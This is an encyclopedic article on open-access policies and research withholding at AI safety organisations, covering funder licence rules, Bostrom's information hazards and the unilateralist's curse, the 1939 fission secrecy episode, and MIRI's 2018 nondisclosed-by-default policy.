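# Open-access publishing and withheld research at AI safety organisations

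## What an open-access policy covers and what it leaves undecided

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through human misuse or the systems' own behaviour. It is done by charities, universities, AI companies, government institutes and groups that test other people's models. Many of these organisations make their publications free to read, and many of those also keep some of their research private. They do so because they fear that a result would help someone do damage or speed up the development of more powerful systems, or because the result is worth money.

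An open-access policy covers only the terms on which people may read and reuse published work. Before those terms apply, the organisation must decide whether to release a result at all, how much of it to release, to whom and when. It can therefore keep a promise to make every paper it publishes open access while publishing only a tenth of what it finds.

### What the term means

The standard definition of open access dates from February 2002, when sixteen people from universities, publishers, library groups and foundations signed a declaration in Budapest. The Budapest Open Access Initiative's *Read the Declaration* calls for research to be freely available on the public internet. Anyone should be able to read, download, copy, distribute, search or link to the full text, and use it for any other lawful purpose. Authors would keep control over the integrity of their work and the right to proper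 credit.

The declaration covers writing that scholars give away without expecting payment. This is mostly journal articles, but it also includes any preprints (manuscripts that authors post before peer review) that scholars "might wish to put online". As "might" implies, the declaration does not oblige scholars to release manuscripts they would rather keep.

Much of what people call open access falls short of the 2002 definition, because readers may read the work but not reuse it. Most machine-learning researchers post their papers on arXiv, a free online repository. Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*, found that about 92% of arXiv papers submitted in 2019 carried a licence that let arXiv distribute the paper but gave nobody else the right to adapt or republish it. In November 2020 arXiv redesigned its licence menu and moved the Creative Commons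 Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit it, to the top. Use of that licence and a close variant rose by 27.8 percentage points, from a base of 5.8%. Such a large rise after a menu change suggests that many authors had given little thought to which licence they chose.

An open-access paper also need not come with the code, data or model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training, which are needed to run it) that the research produced. Authors can release or withhold each of these separately. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always publish a working system, and that they often leave out the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication. People who favour openness disagree about how far it should go. *Reimagining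 Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) records that some participants wanted openness to be mandatory, while others saw the openness of models as a spectrum, with limits and conditions attached.

### Where the promise begins

Research funders' rules show most clearly where open access stops. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, requires the articles it funds to be free to read from the day of publication, normally under a CC BY licence, and forbids publishers to delay access with an embargo (UKRI, 2026). But these rules apply only to peer-reviewed articles accepted by a journal, conference or publishing platform, so they don't cover preprints or results that nobody submits. Authors must state where readers can find the underlying data, even if the data are inaccessible, so a paper with closed data can still comply fully.

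Britain's foreign ministry is more explicit. Its policy (FCDO, 2025) asks for free access to written research "intended for external publication", but leaves others to decide which research that is. The ministry does keep some say over publication, since it reserves the right to make researchers post a preprint when fast access would bring a significant public health, humanitarian, environmental or livelihood benefit.

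Some AI safety funding comes with much stronger terms. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI systems acting together (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners included the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* requires anyone who takes Google.org's money to release code under an open licence within three months of creating it, so grantees cannot keep finished code unreleased beyond that deadline. They must license other intellectual property on similarly open terms by the same deadline, and make data free to access, subject to privacy law. Applicants can decline these terms and still compete for the other funders' money.

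### Why machine-learning papers are free

Machine learning researchers fought for free access to papers, and AI safety organisations took up the practice from them. In October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, then the field's flagship journal, made their resignations public in a letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated to colleagues in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. Full access to the journal cost universities $1,050 a year and individuals $120, and none of that money reached the authors. The editors accepted that a commercial publisher had been useful when papers were hard to circulate, but they saw little benefit in fees that limited access now that papers could circulate online. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who all later became prominent voices on the dangers of AI.

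The editors supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which had existed since the spring of 2000. Its articles were free to everyone, and its authors kept their copyright. According to JMLR, the resignations began in July 2001, after talks about prices and closed access with Kluwer, the older journal's publisher. Holte (2001), the older journal's executive editor, replied in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* that the letter somewhat misrepresented how easily people could get that journal's articles online.

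Meanwhile arXiv was making the journals less important. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 for papers in his own field, and computer scientists later began using it, often posting a paper before any reviewer had seen it. Submissions in all subjects grew from around 3,000 a month in 2001 to over 30,000 in March 2026, according to Physics Today.

By 2018 the main machine-learning conferences, where much of the field's work appears, charged nothing for reading or publishing papers. That year the publisher Springer Nature faced a boycott of its planned subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Citing the magazine *Science*, Price (2018) reports in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* that by 15 May about 3,000 people, mostly academic computer scientists, had promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. They objected to journals that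 charge either authors or readers. Thomas Dietterich, who had also signed the 2001 letter, said the aim was to lower the barriers for scientists with few resources. The journal replied that it could co-exist with open journals and arXiv (Retraction Watch, *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning*, 2018). It began publishing in January 2019 despite the boycott.

The sociologist Robert Merton had described the ideal behind such protests in 1942. Under this ideal, scientific findings come from shared effort and belong to the community, and the discoverer can claim only recognition. Merton called this norm, which is the opposite of secrecy, "communism", but later writers mostly call it communalism.

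Machine-learning researchers also have practical reasons for the norm. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, name two: free sharing spreads the benefits of research across society, and it lets researchers criticise and build on one another's work. But the editors of 2001 and the petitioners of 2018 were arguing about the price of papers that authors wanted everyone to read, and did not address results that an author might prefer to withhold. Such results existed, mostly in companies. Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that when AI researchers withheld something, the usual reason was intellectual property. Withholding research for safety was a newer idea, and researchers needed terms to describe it.

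### Information hazards and dual-use research

Part of that vocabulary came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, because it may cause harm or enable someone to do harm. Bostrom set aside the harms of false information. The harm can be very small. When Bostrom's father missed a football match because of work, he would avoid the news so that he could enjoy the repeat, but the grandfather, who had watched live, gave away the score with his hints and spoiled the evening. Bostrom catalogued such risks without estimating how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether anyone should withhold it.

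Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The term is common in biology, and the University of Illinois defines it similarly, alongside biosafety and biosecurity. For example, a study of how to open a common type of door lock without the key could help a locksmith let in a locked-out tenant or help a burglar break in. Read literally, the definition covers a very large share of useful research, so American officials reserve their strictest oversight for a smaller class, "dual use research of concern", where direct misuse could pose a significant threat. The rules for this smaller class are also unsettled. According to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, an executive order of May 2025 directed federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

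The terms "dual use" and "information hazard" overlap, but dual use is a property of research, while an information hazard is a risk from releasing information. The information doesn't have to come from research, and even a football score can pose such a risk.

### Who takes the decision

Who decides about publication depends mostly on who employs the researchers. At a non-profit such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, the director and senior researchers normally decide, under a board, though funders may set conditions and charity law may require a research charity to publish useful results. In university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, the authors and the professor in charge usually decide. The university rarely steps in unless a sponsor's contract or a law gives it a reason to.

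In a company laboratory, the employer decides whether research is published. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic work under contracts that protect confidential information, and a company can require pre-publication review, in which it must approve a paper before release. In a 2019 statement that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote, Google said it generally seeks to share its research but first reviews the potential for abuse, weighing, among other things, the scale of the benefit against the downside. A company can use the same review to guard trade secrets, and outsiders who see only that a paper never appeared cannot tell whether it was withheld to prevent misuse or to protect those secrets. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established processes for such decisions, partly so that laboratories could not use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

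At a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, officials decide what to publish and answer to a minister. They may also have to protect state secrets or the confidential information of companies whose models they test. An outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI companies' models, usually has to share the decision. It writes its own reports, but a company normally has a say in what the evaluator publishes if the report relies on that company's confidential material.

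### One finding, four choices

Suppose a small team at a non-profit invents a training method that teaches a model to check each step of its work against its instructions. In the team's tests, the model breaks its instructions half as often as before and completes a fifth more programming tasks. The finding is as much capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more able) as it is safety research, and the team cannot share the safety benefit without also sharing the capability gain.

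The team must first decide whether to tell anyone outside about the method. If it does, other researchers may catch a mistake in the tests, and companies that adopt the method will have models that follow instructions better. Those companies will also have more capable models sooner, which is a drawback if the team believes that the field is already advancing faster than its safety work. Much of the decision depends on the team's guess about how soon another group will find the method. If that is likely to happen within the year, withholding the method achieves very little, and Whittlestone and Ovadya count this among the main reasons for doubt about withholding.

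If the team leans towards release, it must then decide whether to release everything including the code, the method without the code, or only the test results. Withholding details protects less than one might expect. Bostrom points out that a general idea can be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and that sometimes just showing that something is possible helps. If the team released only the test results, every competitor would learn that such a method exists, but researchers would lack what they need to check the safety claim.

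The team then has to decide who receives the method. Under tiered disclosure, it could send the full method to the safety staff of four large companies and a government institute, and give the public a summary. The recipients could use the method at once, but the four companies are also the ones best able to exploit the gain in capability, and smaller laboratories would fall further behind. Whittlestone and Ovadya warn that less openness may concentrate control over AI in a few rich groups and countries.

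The team still has to decide when to publish. A six-month delay would let it look for side effects. Delay is most useful when someone has work to do in the meantime. In computer security, for example, a software maker can fix a flaw before the person who found it makes it public. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which gave it time to watch for misuse. In this case nobody has an obvious fix to make, so the case for a long delay looks weak unless the team can say what it would do with the time.

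Suppose the team compromises by publishing a free conference paper that describes the method now and releasing the code six months later. UKRI's rules would allow this if the paper carried the right licence and a statement about access to the underlying materials. They would also allow the team to publish nothing. If Google.org had funded the team, the same compromise would break the terms of the grant, because the code would be due three months after the team wrote it.

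## Before 2018: publishing as the default and the first arguments for holding back

Writing was the main output of the earliest AI safety organisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute sold no product and ran no AI system that outsiders could use. It posted its papers free on its website, beginning with Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. Its staff wanted to convince AI researchers that a machine more intelligent than people could be dangerous, and to find people able to work on the problem, and charging for the papers would have hindered both aims.

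OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges, and it made publishing part of its public identity. OpenAI (2015) announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work, including code, and that it would share any patents with the world. The founders explained that a laboratory with no shareholders could build value for everyone. The announcement encouraged publication without requiring it, which left room to withhold some work.

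Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chair, to warn that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. He linked to a blog post, *Should AI Be Open?*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post's argument for Musk. If AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

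OpenAI (2024) released this exchange during a legal dispute with Musk, but ended its quotation from Sutskever at that phrase, with an ellipsis. In the full email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted from the court record, Sutskever goes on to call sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. The exchange does not amount to a policy, but it shows that within a month of announcing OpenAI's openness, two of its leaders privately expected that openness to shrink, and one of them valued it partly as a way to hire people.

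### How true information can do harm

Nick Bostrom had already catalogued Sutskever's worry that a published method might help someone reckless, along with many others, in his 2011 paper on information hazards. Several of his categories apply directly to research. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and an author can reduce it by leaving those details out. Omitting details works much less well against an idea hazard, which comes from the general idea itself.

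An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already public. Someone who wants to do damage has many options and must find the effective ones, so a paper that picks out the worst weaknesses saves that person a long search. This is awkward for safety researchers, whose job includes finding those weaknesses. Hiding information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

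Other categories concern who gains from the information. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who wishes us harm. If the information helps a rival who may not be hostile, it is a competitiveness hazard. Bostrom included the loss of a firm's intellectual property in this category, so a company could truthfully call a result an information hazard when only its own profits were at risk. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new powers and some of the consequences are bad, even if no particular enemy or rival benefits. Bostrom's main example was the physics that led to nuclear weapons, and capabilities research raises the same concern.

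Bostrom argued that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger, and he did not recommend secrecy as the general answer. When a response is needed, researchers can put less effort into discovering the dangerous information, or release more information if the danger comes from a partial picture. Bostrom also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that people with access to secrets gain status from them. But scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, which is a reason to involve outsiders in the decision.

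### Bostrom's argument about openness in AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, circulated in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017, Bostrom asked what would happen if AI developers released their code and ideas as promptly as they could. In the short run, releasing software would spread existing techniques faster, because it costs almost nothing to copy and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. Bostrom expected the benefit to be small, since so much was already public.

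Over several years, incentives start to matter. If a law or a strong norm forced every developer to be open, companies might invest less, because they could no longer profit from being the only one with an idea. A single laboratory that chose to be open would be less likely to reduce investment, and Bostrom's best guess was that its openness would speed up progress. The laboratory would also find hiring easier, since researchers build their reputations by publishing. Faster progress over this period seemed good on balance, despite worries about weapons, surveillance and jobs.

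Bostrom argued that once AI approaches or exceeds human ability in general, openness matters mainly because it makes the race between developers closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, and more will be near the front. He imagined that once the leading team's system works, the team needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it. A team two years ahead can take the six months, but one that is three weeks ahead must either skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. It faces the same choice if the control method makes the system slower. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

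One advantage of a closer race is that no small group could easily keep the power of AI for itself, which was one of Musk's stated reasons for OpenAI. Bostrom accepted this but thought that many independent AI powers would find it harder to coordinate against common dangers. He therefore judged a closer race to be harmful overall by the standards of someone whose main aim is to avoid human extinction or a similar permanent disaster. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, since openness might bring AI's benefits sooner and spread them more widely.

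Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques much more favourably, calling it "unambiguously good" as long as it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He argued that developers get plenty of feedback about what their systems can do but far less about whether they are safe, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety and have more to gain from outside critics. Outsiders may also care more than the developer about safety, which benefits everyone, and less about making the system powerful. He saw both benefits and risks in disclosing how capable current systems are. Disclosure helps governments and others prepare, but in a simple model Bostrom had built with two colleagues, it made the race more dangerous even when it revealed nothing about how to build the systems.

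The condition about spillover matters a great deal in practice because Bostrom's distinction does not settle whether to publish work that improves both safety and capability, like the imaginary non-profit team's training method.

Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, the plan in Sutskever's email. If the critical stage was still far off, anything released early would have spread by then anyway, so early openness would do little to make the final race closer. But a laboratory that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI, and the hope that laboratories would share it was one of the main reasons to favour openness.

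These arguments were theoretical, and Bostrom called the conclusions tentative. They depended largely on quantities that nobody knew, such as how far ahead the leader would be. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement about openness both within the AI safety community and outside it, and considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far concerns one laboratory, but a dangerous result is more likely to get out when several groups hold it. Suppose that five groups do, that publication would do more harm than good, and that each group independently makes the right decision to withhold the result with probability 0.9. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. With ten groups, that chance would be about 65%.

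Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) set out the general model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. An action has an unknown true value V*. Each of N well-meaning agents observes V* plus a random error, and acts if the sum is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x, an agent wrongly favours a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). At least one of the N agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, then p is about 0.16, and the probability that at least one of four agents makes the mistake is about 0.5.

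In the model, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. This problem arises even though no agent is selfish or leans towards acting. Winning bidders at auctions overpay for the same reason.

The 41% figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and talk to one another, so when one group misjudges a result, others may well misjudge it too. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would fall to 10%. For real groups, it is probably between 10% and 41%.

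Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. The groups can pool their evidence before anyone acts, although this may be impossible if telling the others would itself be the disputed disclosure, or if a group doesn't know who else has the result. Without consulting the others, a group can ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour of acting, because its choice makes a difference only in that case. This should make it more cautious. In the paper's worked example, a lone agent would act if it estimated the value of acting to be above zero, but with two agents each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four only if it is above 1.

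A group can also keep its own opinion but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. In the example with five groups, a majority vote would cut the chance of wrongful publication from 41% to just under 1%, again assuming independent mistakes. If no vote is possible, a group can publish only when it expects that most of the others would agree. A large group of American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the next year produced guidelines.

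By the same arithmetic, useful papers are more likely to be withheld when any one party can block publication. If a useful paper needs the approval of five reviewers, and each independently has a 90% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one refuses is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. A laboratory that gives its lawyers, security staff and managers a veto each may therefore suppress papers that most of them would want to release.

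Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that many people who acted alone, against the views of their peers, did a lot of good. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed a leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession to criticise the argument. In their original paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse merely offset the pressure to conform. That answer makes their advice depend on the setting. Prizes for being first push scientists towards publishing, while commercial interests may push a company towards withholding.

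Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the model but thought that institutions often prevent the problem. A chemist who overrates a possible malaria drug does little harm by passing it on, because later trials test for side effects. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious where such protection is missing, which he linked to rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he thought all three applied to future AI.

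### Szilard and the fission papers

Physicists had tried to solve this problem in 1939, and writers on information hazards drew on their experience. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom mentions Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, as evidence that scientists could have foreseen the danger of nuclear research by 1933. That year, Szilard began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the idea.

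The discovery of uranium fission, announced in January 1939, made the danger more concrete. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that publication might have to stop and promising to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about Columbia's fission research and did not mention secrecy.

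By mid-March both Columbia teams had found that fission releases neutrons, the particles needed for a chain reaction. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, and then Szilard and Edward Teller pressed for delay. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. Bostrom and colleagues would later recommend a similar deference to the majority. Joliot's team in Paris published the same finding in *Nature* before Szilard could cable them.

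Szilard did not give up, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released. The group telegraphed Paris to propose that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too, which mattered because nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office.

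Joliot refused. The French team believed in open science and expected others to publish first if they waited, which could have lost them funding for work on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind the plan. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of German hands. According to the official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Joliot's apparent reason was a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* because its authors had sent it in before all the Americans joined the agreement. Weart's account suggests that Joliot had other reasons too.

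One refusal ended the plan, and publication went on freely for about another year, although a few authors held papers back. Then, in April 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee, and American physicists' silence soon became fairly complete. They withheld important results, including the finding that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and the idea that reactors could produce plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Louis Turner, the Princeton physicist behind the plutonium idea, asked Szilard whether to withhold his paper on it. German physicists, who lacked the American figures for carbon, gave up on graphite after a discouraging measurement of their own. This is the best evidence that secrecy slowed them, though they might not have changed course even if they had seen the American result.

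The secrecy also had drawbacks. The *Physical Review* did not publish the withheld papers until 1946, many months after the war ended, according to APS News (2024), so some authors waited years for public credit. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. The secrecy also did not restrain the countries that kept it, two of which went on to build the bomb together.

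Szilard had advantages that AI researchers lack. In early 1939 only two groups were doing the crucial experiment, one editor saw most of the American papers, and many of the physicists feared the same enemy. Around 1980, American cryptographers agreed to a milder form of restraint, voluntary government review of their papers. AI researchers in 2018 had no such arrangement, and they could post a paper on arXiv without asking any journal editor.

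### Proposals and forecasts in 2018

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues suggested alternatives to full openness in their report on the malicious use of AI. They asked researchers to take possible misuse into account when choosing what to work on, and to warn the people affected when they could foresee harm. In technical areas of special concern, they suggested assessing the risks of a result before publication to decide how much to release. Developers could also let people use a capability through a central service, under set conditions, without releasing the code. Some results could be shared only with organisations that had good information security and suitable ethical standards. Brundage and colleagues offered these as ideas to explore, and did not say who would assess a paper or choose the trusted organisations.

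OpenAI wrote on a mission page from around 2017 that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that it expected eventually to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. OpenAI said in its Charter of April 2018 that it published most of its AI research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

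Like Bostrom's, this division between safety research and other research is hard to apply to work that belongs to both. The Charter also gave no test for withholding a paper and named nobody to apply one. It did not repeat the pledge about private benefit, so readers who later saw OpenAI publish less could not tell from the Charter whether the reason was safety or commerce. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of commitments for the company, none of which concerned publishing research. MIRI changed course more sharply than OpenAI in November 2018, announcing that most of its new results would be nondisclosed by default.

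## 2018 to 2024: MIRI keeps most of its research private

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced the new rule on Thanksgiving Day 2018 in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, which other MIRI staff helped to write. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had previously published by default, though it had hesitated over individual papers. By one account, it spent almost six months deciding whether to release a paper on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

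Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all its findings. Companies already withheld results for commercial reasons, so MIRI was first only in doing so as a general rule and for safety. OpenAI had forecast in its Charter that it would publish less, and was still in the early stages of acting on that forecast.

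The rule accompanied a new research programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting systems are hard to understand. MIRI wanted a different foundation, designed from the start so that people could see what a system was doing and direct it towards a chosen goal. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares disclosed little more about the technical work and said MIRI would not distribute the details any time soon.

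### Why MIRI thought outsiders would lose little

Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example that in 1700 even the best mathematicians were confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student today can learn to think about infinity clearly. Soares believed that people were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

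Half-finished work is hard to pass on. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at Faraday's stage. Engineers were not using logical induction, and he often met people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why it had written them. He thought AI might cause a catastrophe, possibly soon, so he wanted researchers to spend their time on new results rather than on explaining old ones or defending their hunches to a wide audience.

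This is a good reason not to write polished papers, but a weak reason for secrecy. If outsiders can't use the ideas, MIRI could have posted its rough notes without explanation and lost almost no time. To justify keeping them private, Soares also had to argue that someone might eventually misuse them.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares made that argument by comparing two pieces of mathematics. One, interval arithmetic, is a method for tracking rounding errors. A computer normally stores a single approximate number, but with interval arithmetic it stores a lower and an upper bound, and each operation returns new bounds. For example, if a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, its square root lies between about 1.378 and 1.450. The method makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. Someone who discovered it could tell everyone and be sure it wouldn't speed up AI. If MIRI's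 insights turned out to be like this, Soares wrote, it should spread them as widely as possible.

Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still use it to reason about their algorithms. But nobody can sort pictures of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a working image classifier without thinking about it much. A mathematician who worked out the basic rules of probability could not have foreseen the image classifier. If an insight about making AI safe were like this, publishing it could speed up capabilities research years later, in a way nobody had considered.

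Soares thought MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it had, so he concluded it should delay releases, perhaps for a very long time. In effect, he was saying that nobody can check whether deep theoretical work meets Bostrom's condition that openness about safety must not spill over into other kinds of openness.

The trouble with this argument is that it applies to almost any important idea. Researchers can hardly show that a result will never lead to something harmful, so a group that waits for proof of harmlessness may never publish. Soares also listed some of the risks of delay. The later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would waste effort rediscovering it.

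Soares also conceded that the argument was weaker if deep learning (gradient descent applied to large neural networks) was already close to producing powerful AI. A new theory of optimisation would then have no time to influence capabilities, and most of its value would come from making deep learning safer. MIRI's staff disagreed about how likely this was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case. Deep learning went on to produce today's most capable systems, so the danger MIRI was guarding against looks smaller in hindsight than it could have in 2018.

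### Thinking behind closed doors

MIRI also had a psychological reason for keeping research private, which drew more on its own experience than its other reasons did. Soares reported that many researchers, including himself, avoided ideas when they had not yet thought through the effect on capabilities. He feared that the avoided ideas might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. MIRI had tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process and everyone's active support. Participants said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely there.

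These were the impressions of people who believed in the project, and they may have felt freer without doing better research. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gave the policy a purpose unrelated to distrust of colleagues. Researchers had been considering whether an idea was dangerous before mentioning it to anyone at MIRI. Under the new rule, they could share it internally at once and consider the danger only if someone proposed to send it further. Soares thought they would gain by postponing the fear even if it turned out to be silly.

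### The costs MIRI predicted

Soares expected the policy to make MIRI's own work harder in five ways:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, with fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less useful criticism from visitors and outside scholars.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
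- Secrecy would bring its own overhead, both practical and social.

MIRI planned to work hard to offset some of the damage to recruiting. Soares was not very worried about slowing down researchers elsewhere. He expected that the other drawbacks, which were lost feedback, lost funding and overhead, would "probably" affect MIRI in full. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 MIRI had more money and no longer thought persuading the wider field was what it did best. One reader replied that closed-by-default research was a very bad strategy for outreach or for building a field, but made sense for an organisation that cared only about making progress itself.

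Keeping research private did no obvious harm to MIRI's hiring or funding. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire around ten researchers in two years. By the end of 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February, though part of that period came before it announced the policy. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, counted about $6.4 million in support that year and said MIRI would hold no formal winter fundraiser. But $4.38 million of that support came from one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. A large funder can send someone to talk to the researchers and judge their work, while small donors have to rely much more on what an organisation publishes. Nobody knows how many small donors gave their money elsewhere.

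### What happened inside

A MIRI staff member later described the rule as a light one, saying that if everyone working on a research programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without much bureaucracy. MIRI meant the rule to remove pressure to decide too early, not to override researchers' considered conclusions. The staff member also warned that machine learning rewards publication so strongly that many people would call their work obviously safe when the evidence did not support this. A MIRI-funded researcher said that the policy did not directly affect them and that they published the vast majority of their work.

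Some former researchers remember stricter secrecy, though their accounts depend on memory and often concern private conversations. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, left before the announcement, so she describes the secrecy that grew up around the new programme rather than the policy Soares published. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have to admit that it existed. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely linked training organisation.) Researchers were supposed to take their projects to an executive, who could put them in touch with colleagues doing similar work. She also said that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because open discussion might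 bring it sooner.

In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she identified the executive as Soares, who remembered the events differently. He said various researchers had wanted to do closed research and then argued at length about whether the results, the direction of the work, or even the list of people involved should be private. To get everyone back to research, he had told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor answered that she remembered hearing the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above, and that she had complained about it, after which MIRI might have changed it. She accepted that not everyone remembered such a rule. In both accounts, researchers kept parts of their work from colleagues and Soares was the person to consult, but the accounts differ on whether he was giving an order or offering help.

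Several readers defended the stricter version. One pointed out that people with government security clearances work this way all the time, but admitted to having no idea how MIRI had done it. Another explained that "need to know" rules don't imply that colleagues are untrustworthy. Even careful people occasionally let something slip, and a single slip does less damage if each person knows only part of the secret. A third suggested that an organisation has to set up such rules before it has a dangerous secret, because afterwards may be too late.

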